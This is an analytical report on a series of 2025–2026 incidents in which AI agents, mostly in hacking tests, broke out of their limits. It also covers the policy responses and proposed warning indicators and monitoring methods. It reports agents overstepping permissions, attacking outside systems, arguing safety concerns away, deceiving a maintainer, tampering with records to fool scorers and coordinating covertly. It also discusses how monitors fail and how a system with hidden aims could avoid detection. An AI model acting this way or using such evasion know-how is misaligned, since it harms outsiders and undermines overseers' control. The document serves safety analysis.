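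In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. It would also require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

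The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Lieu has argued that the dispute showed why Washington needs a graduated procedure instead of an improvised trade order. The bill fits that dispute well but is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. The break-ins by Claude models and the attack on the software maintainer also began in tests.

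Such an exemption is sensible in that developers might test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. But lawmakers could exempt behaviour that stays inside the test and still cover attacks on outsiders. A shutdown requirement would also have done little about the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI was able to stop that run and its staff decided not to.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and he will join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House in January. The department would have 90 days to write the rules, so if the bill became law on 31 December, they would not be due until the end of March 2027. Mark (2026) reports in *AI kill switch bill is dead* that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked an attempt in September to pass kill-switch legislation quickly.

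The FRONTIER Act, also introduced on 23 July, would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft that its sponsors published in June. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports, which might have weakened the state laws whose sponsors were citing the July incidents as a warning. In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but the bill's sponsors had not published the new text by the end of the month.

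At the end of September, OpenAI and other companies agreed with the White House to strengthen their internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball reports that the commitments are non-binding and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version. OpenAI's head of global affairs said the companies still had to make the commitments more specific.

### Talks between governments

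In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

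The incident channel could be useful if one country's agents attack systems in the other. But the two governments have wider reasons to discuss AI, and would probably have done so without the July incidents.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. If these promises had been in force, OpenAI might have shared its 27 June alert, but only if it had judged the incident serious.

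On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Nobody has adopted such a framework yet, and his deadline is November 2027.

### How the predictions have done so far

OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, and within two days of its own security alert it announced that the agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. People disagreed about what the attack meant. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as mainly operational failures, but about a month later it acknowledged that its models' reasoning and recklessness had also contributed. Anthropic had the records it needed to correct itself and chose to publish what it found, but a developer with more to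 lose might not publish.

Some people dismissed the danger. Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first", and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. Congress passes few bills on any subject within four months, so the lack of a new federal law doesn't prove that it found the incidents harmless.

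Some evidence supports the fear that people would respond by building faster. Thickstun pointed out that the abilities that let a model attack also help it defend, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models within four months. But they were already competing before July and would probably have released new models anyway, so the releases show only that the incidents didn't slow the race, not that they sped it up.

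Preparation seems to have helped, though less in Congress than its advocates hoped. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors already had a draft, so the bill was ready within days, but it has not passed. Engineers achieved more because they controlled the systems and needed no one else's agreement. Within weeks, they had isolated tests that had been open to the internet and extended monitoring to runs that nobody had been watching. So far, the incidents have led to technical fixes, as aircraft accidents do, more than to the political awakening some had hoped for.

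Whether any of this has made another incident less likely is still unknown. Many of the cases that companies disclosed in the autumn had happened in July or earlier, so the growing list does not show that the repairs failed. A quiet autumn would not show that they worked either. In its first review, Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. To be 95 percent confident that the rate had at least halved, to one in 47,000, it would need about

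3 × 47,000 = 141,000

further runs without a break-in, as many as in that whole review. The runs would also have to give the model the same chance to reach the internet, and Anthropic has deliberately taken that chance away. A clean result under the new conditions would be evidence that the isolation works, but not that the models have become more willing to leave outsiders alone.

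## What the cases share, and which warning signs they support

Most of the repairs after July addressed the failures that had just happened. Comparing the cases helps show what might warn of a different failure. In the table, a "line" is a limit the operator had set or a careful person would have assumed.

| Case | Task and access | Error | Did the model see the line? | Who noticed, and how long after | Harm | What limited it |
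|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build an application, with access to the live database | Scope | Unclear, though it had a written order to change nothing | The user, delay unclear | Loss of the live database | A rollback that the agent had said would fail |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Fix a routine bug, with permission to delete the live system | Probably scope | No sign of it | Delay unclear | 13-hour outage | It hit one service in one region, according to Amazon |
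| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Hacking exercise, internet open by accident | Scope | It saw that the task was impossible but never checked its permission | Anthropic, about seven months | Break-in, one person's data read | It ran out of tokens |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Contribute code, with a public blog | Unclear | Unclear | The maintainer, almost at once | Public attack on a volunteer | Very little |
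| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Hacking exercise, internet open by accident | Scope | It knew the company was real and assumed it had permission | Anthropic, up to three months | Theft of user data, one account deleted | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, 2026 | Hacking exercise, internet open by accident | Scope | Yes, then it argued the concern away | Anthropic, up to three months | Malicious code on 15 systems, one company's database entered | PyPI removed the package within an hour |
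| Anthropic's internal model, 2026 | Hacking exercise, internet open by accident | Scope | Only late in the run | Anthropic, up to three months | Break-in, files copied | It stopped by itself |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hacking test, with a login to a package store that could reach the internet | Scope and goal | Many agents did | Hugging Face, two to three days; OpenAI, nine days | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face cut off access |
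| Police tip, July 2026 | Invent and do tasks on live web pages | Scope | No sign of it | Anthropic, 72 days | One false tip | A spam filter |
| UK test, July 2026 | Hacking exercise, internet open on purpose | Scope | It suspected the site was real but treated the people as characters | A member of the public, then AISI, up to three days | No lasting harm found | Wary strangers, then AISI stopped the runs |

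On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, every one of these is a deviation, the lowest class.

### What recurs and what differs

In five of the ten cases, the agent had run out of permitted ways to finish, at least in some runs. But nothing seems to have blocked Kiro or the model that wrote the police tip, so these failures often involve an impossible task but don't require one.

Access wider than the task needed is even more common. Kiro could delete a system it only had to repair, and the UK agents had open internet access when they needed only a few tools. But such access usually does no harm. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that its models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere. Most of the UK runs also stayed within bounds. A study of failures alone would miss that successful runs can have the same excess access.

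Live monitoring was weak or absent in most of the cases. The UK test was the only one in which the organisation running the agents learned of the problem from its own alarm and stopped them straight away. Strangers, customers and victims noticed several of the others, and later reviews found five. Victims do not detect problems reliably either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, the agents were active for more than four days in total, including about two and a half inside the company's systems.

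Six of the ten cases came from hacking tests, but this doesn't prove that agents are most dangerous there. Testers keep complete transcripts, which Anthropic could search months later. Few ordinary users keep anything comparable, so similar events in offices may be harder to find.

The cases differ in how many agents took part and whether they hid anything. Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its four incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5. In the UK test, copies of Mythos 5 posed as an independent reviewer and left accounts for other agents to use. The PyPI exercise had no reviewer to persuade and no other agents to find, which may fully explain the difference. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model that worked alone and hid nothing in one setting will behave the same way in another.

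The agents also reached the internet in different ways, so no single check would have stopped them all. A configuration check would have revealed Anthropic's open connection but not the unknown flaws at OpenAI, and AISI had given its agents access on purpose.

### Faults in the model and faults around it

Engineers who work on aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process, gets feedback from it, and acts on its own picture of what the process is doing. An accident can follow if a command is missing, wrong, late or cut short, even if no part has broken. For example, a thermostat next to an open window will overheat the rest of the house while working as designed. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization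 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI and point out that an AI system can also cause harm while operating as its developers trained it to.

In the 2026 tests, the agents' work was the process, and the controllers were the staff and tools that could restrict or stop it. The control loop failed at a different point in each organisation. Anthropic got no feedback during its runs, so its staff continued to believe the environments were sealed. AISI got feedback late, from general security monitoring. At OpenAI on 27 June, the feedback arrived and responders read it correctly, but nobody gave the command to stop. On 5 July OpenAI acted, but on incomplete information, because its leaders did not know about the message board.

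On 19 July the command came too late, nearly three hours after agents had read OpenAI's stored secrets. For a control loop to prevent harm,

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm.

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, responders would have started pausing the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets, but half an hour would have been far too long to wait in the flash crash.

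Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its code. They based the company on real developers' published policies, the law, and research on controlling AI. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they name nobody responsible for setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing and restricting a system. They name someone who can widen an agent's use but nobody who can narrow it.

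Real companies may have such people without mentioning them. Still, OpenAI's response on 27 June shows why it matters who is responsible for a pause. The on-call staff could advise on whether to stop the run, but it is unclear whether anyone had a duty to stop it unless somebody proved it was safe.

Investigators can distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the system around it by changing one and keeping the other. When Anthropic put Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in Mythos 5's position, they refused to continue, which points to a fault in Mythos 5. Changing the system also matters. Anthropic says the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the filter that stops dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

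If either a better model or a better system would have prevented an incident, dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. AISI treats alignment and security as separate duties. The test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and the model should stay within its limits even if the environment fails.

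STPA has limits here. Barrett and colleagues have worked it out only for a simple loop, and not yet for systems with many agents, such as 700 agents attacking together. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw different loops from the same documents. STPA is also a way to identify how control could fail, not to estimate how likely each failure is.

### Seven indicators and how they could mislead

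The cases support at least seven warning signs. The lead times below are measured to the start of the harm and rely on hindsight, because nobody is known to have noticed the earliest signs when they appeared.

| Indicator | What to measure | Supporting case | Lead time in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access attempts | Attempts to get past a limit, per 1,000 runs | OpenAI's training run of 8 May | 64 days |
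| Continuing past a noted boundary | Share of runs in which the model mentions a limit or a possible real victim and then goes ahead | Mythos 5 before it published its package | About 7 to 24 hours |
| Unplanned communication | Messages and files that agents exchange outside the approved tool, and what they contain | OpenAI's message board, from 12 May | 60 days |
| Alerts closed without stopping the run | Share of confirmed severe alerts after which the run continued | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | 14 days |
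| Return after a repair | Time from a repair until agents find another way round the limit | OpenAI's agents back on the internet on 8 July | 3 days |
| Unsolvable tasks | Share of tasks that no permitted method can complete | The 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's hacking test | Available before the run starts |
| Detection gap | Time from the first act outside the limits until a person notices | The police tip and the Opus 4.6 break-in | None, but it shows how long the next incident could run |

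Five of the seven warning signs rest mainly on the Hugging Face case. They fit it well partly because they come from it, so developers should test them on other incidents before relying on the lead times.

Small counts of unauthorised access attempts vary a lot by chance. If a thousand runs a month usually produce two attempts, four or more will turn up by chance about one month in seven, so an apparent doubling may not mean the underlying rate has risen. A plain count also ignores scale. Anthropic says its internal model scanned about 9,000 outside targets in a single run, which would count the same as a run with one attempt. In hacking tests, only attempts on targets outside the exercise should count.

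Minor cases are worth recording because they can point to a later victim. On 13 May, according to OpenAI, an agent used a stranger's publicly exposed key to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The intrusion at Hugging Face began 59 days later.

**Continuing past a noted boundary** is an indicator that depends on the model writing down its doubts. iTnews reports that in the UK test, the agent judged that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated its developers as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7, however, hardly ever wrote about permission. Training can also remove the signal. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. A new model that mentions fewer boundaries may therefore be crossing fewer of them or only writing less about them.

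Unplanned communication between agents can be a warning sign, but counting all the messages can miss the change that matters, as it did in OpenAI's training, where only the serious cases increased. Some messages are innocent, such as notes that agents left as a memory aid or to test a system and that other agents then found. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store, the agents left messages in a different way, which a detector built for the earlier kind might have missed.

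The content of the messages would have been more informative. On the first evening of the July message board, agents mostly asked questions and made requests, and only later turned to fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents assigning work to one another is a clearer sign of an organised effort than any number of requests for help. These signs would not warn of an agent working alone, which is what happened in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

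A team can lower the number of confirmed alerts closed without stopping the run by confirming fewer alerts. Something similar happened in Anthropic's training, where reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on faulty environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A count of confirmed alerts would leave out those mistakes, so someone else should recheck a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

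**Return after a repair.** OpenAI's staff did not detect the second breakout, so the early July repair would have looked successful in their records. A long period without a detected breakout could also mean that nobody had run a difficult task since the repair.

**Unsolvable tasks.** A task that no model has solved may only be very hard, so a person has to check whether a permitted solution exists. Few of OpenAI's agents joined the message board, which suggests that most agents with impossible tasks do nothing dangerous. Developers also make some tasks impossible on purpose, to teach models to stop, so the figure to reduce is the share of tasks that are impossible by accident. One example is the misconfigured test that earlier led a model to try to get into AISI's own systems.

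**Detection gap.** Better searching can make the average look worse. Suppose a company catches four incidents after one hour each, and a review then finds two more that are 180 days old. The average gap rises from one hour to about

(2 × 180 days) ÷ 6 = 60 days,

although the company now knows more than before. Incidents that nobody has found do not count at all. Planting harmless test incidents and timing the response avoids both problems.

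### When most alarms are false

Turning an indicator into an alarm brings a further difficulty, because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. Out of a million runs, 100 are dangerous and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe runs. The share of alarms that are right is

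90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent.

At half an hour each, these 10,089 alarms would take about 5,000 hours to check. A company with a million runs a week would need about 144 people checking alarms for 35 hours a week. A reviewer who checked 16 alarms a day would find a dangerous run about once every seven working days, and might well come to expect the next alarm to be false.

That expectation can be badly wrong in a different setting. In the UK test, 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent) were dangerous, so the same alarm would have been right about 89 percent of the time. But some hacking tests carry much less risk. At the rate Anthropic found in its first review, about one break-in per 23,500 runs, the alarm would be right only 0.4 percent of the time. Responders therefore need to know the conditions of the run, such as whether it has a route to the internet, whether its tasks are solvable and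 how the model has behaved before. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders already knew that agents were moving through a network they were not supposed to attack, so the low odds for an unexamined alarm no longer applied.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another monitor checks only the flagged runs, with the same accuracy and independent errors. It confirms 81 of the 90 dangerous runs and about 100 of the 9,999 safe ones, so about 45 percent of the remaining alarms are correct, and three people could handle them. However, it also dismisses nine dangerous runs that the first monitor caught.

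It is hard to make two monitors err independently. If the second monitor dismissed only half of the false alarms, fewer than 2 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought may also accept the same bad argument. Anthropic's monitor accepted one when it concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second monitor should use different evidence, such as the actions alone or network records that the agent cannot edit.

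An alarm that catches fewer dangerous runs can be more useful if it rarely goes off by mistake. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys meant to reveal an intruder. If 100 of a million runs were dangerous, and a decoy caught only 30 percent of them but wrongly flagged just one safe run in 100,000, it would produce about 40 alarms, 30 of them correct.

Long runs need stricter alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 sounds accurate, but in a safe run of 1,400 actions, about as many as Mythos 5 took before it published its package, the chance of at least one false alarm is

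1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent.

The agent also keeps working while staff check an alert. Pausing a run does little harm if staff can resume it later, so for severe alerts it makes sense to pause first and check afterwards. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when on-call staff do not respond.

Someone also has to be available to respond to alerts at all hours. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. The timing may be a coincidence, but agents keep working when most staff are at home. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that severe alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

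### What a system with hidden aims would show

Nearly all the agents in these cases were trying to finish a task. They had little reason to hide what they were doing, and many wrote down their plans or left obvious traces. A system that hid its aims, like the one in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would have a reason to avoid showing these warning signs. It could stay within its permissions, give up on impossible tasks and communicate only through approved tools until it saw a chance worth taking.

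A clean record is therefore good evidence against recklessness but poor evidence against hidden aims. Suppose a safe model has a 90 percent chance of getting through a month without setting off any indicator, and a reckless one has a 10 percent chance. If testers start with a 5 percent suspicion that the model is reckless, a clean month reduces it to

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6 percent.

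Now suppose they suspect hidden aims instead, again at 5 percent, and that a model with hidden aims is careful enough to have a 95 percent chance of a clean month. The same record gives

(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.3 percent.

The suspicion has risen slightly. These numbers are invented, and a real system might be clumsier, given titotal's argument about overconfident plotters. But the record helps only to the extent that the system makes mistakes.

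Using the indicators to improve models could make this worse. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor. To avoid encouraging this, Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training. Choosing between models can have a similar effect even without a penalty. A developer that trains five versions and releases the one with the lowest indicator readings may get either the safest version or the one best at avoiding detection.

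Agents concealed things in some of the cases, always in service of a task. Mythos 5 hid its identity from a software maintainer, and OpenAI's agents altered records to fool a scorer. This is evidence that agents can deceive when they have a reason to, but not that any of them had a lasting aim of its own to hide. Concealment also makes warning signs less reliable when they depend on an agent's own record. Wijk and colleagues found altered transcripts, while OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

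Indicators that measure the surrounding system are more reliable than those that measure the model's behaviour. The time staff take to notice a planted incident and the share of real alerts they don't act on affect how far any agent could get, regardless of its goals. David Rein tested this directly by playing the part of a hostile model inside Anthropic. But his estimate of how soon a real hostile model would be caught assumes that monitors can read its reasoning, and a model that planned without writing out its reasoning could take longer to catch.
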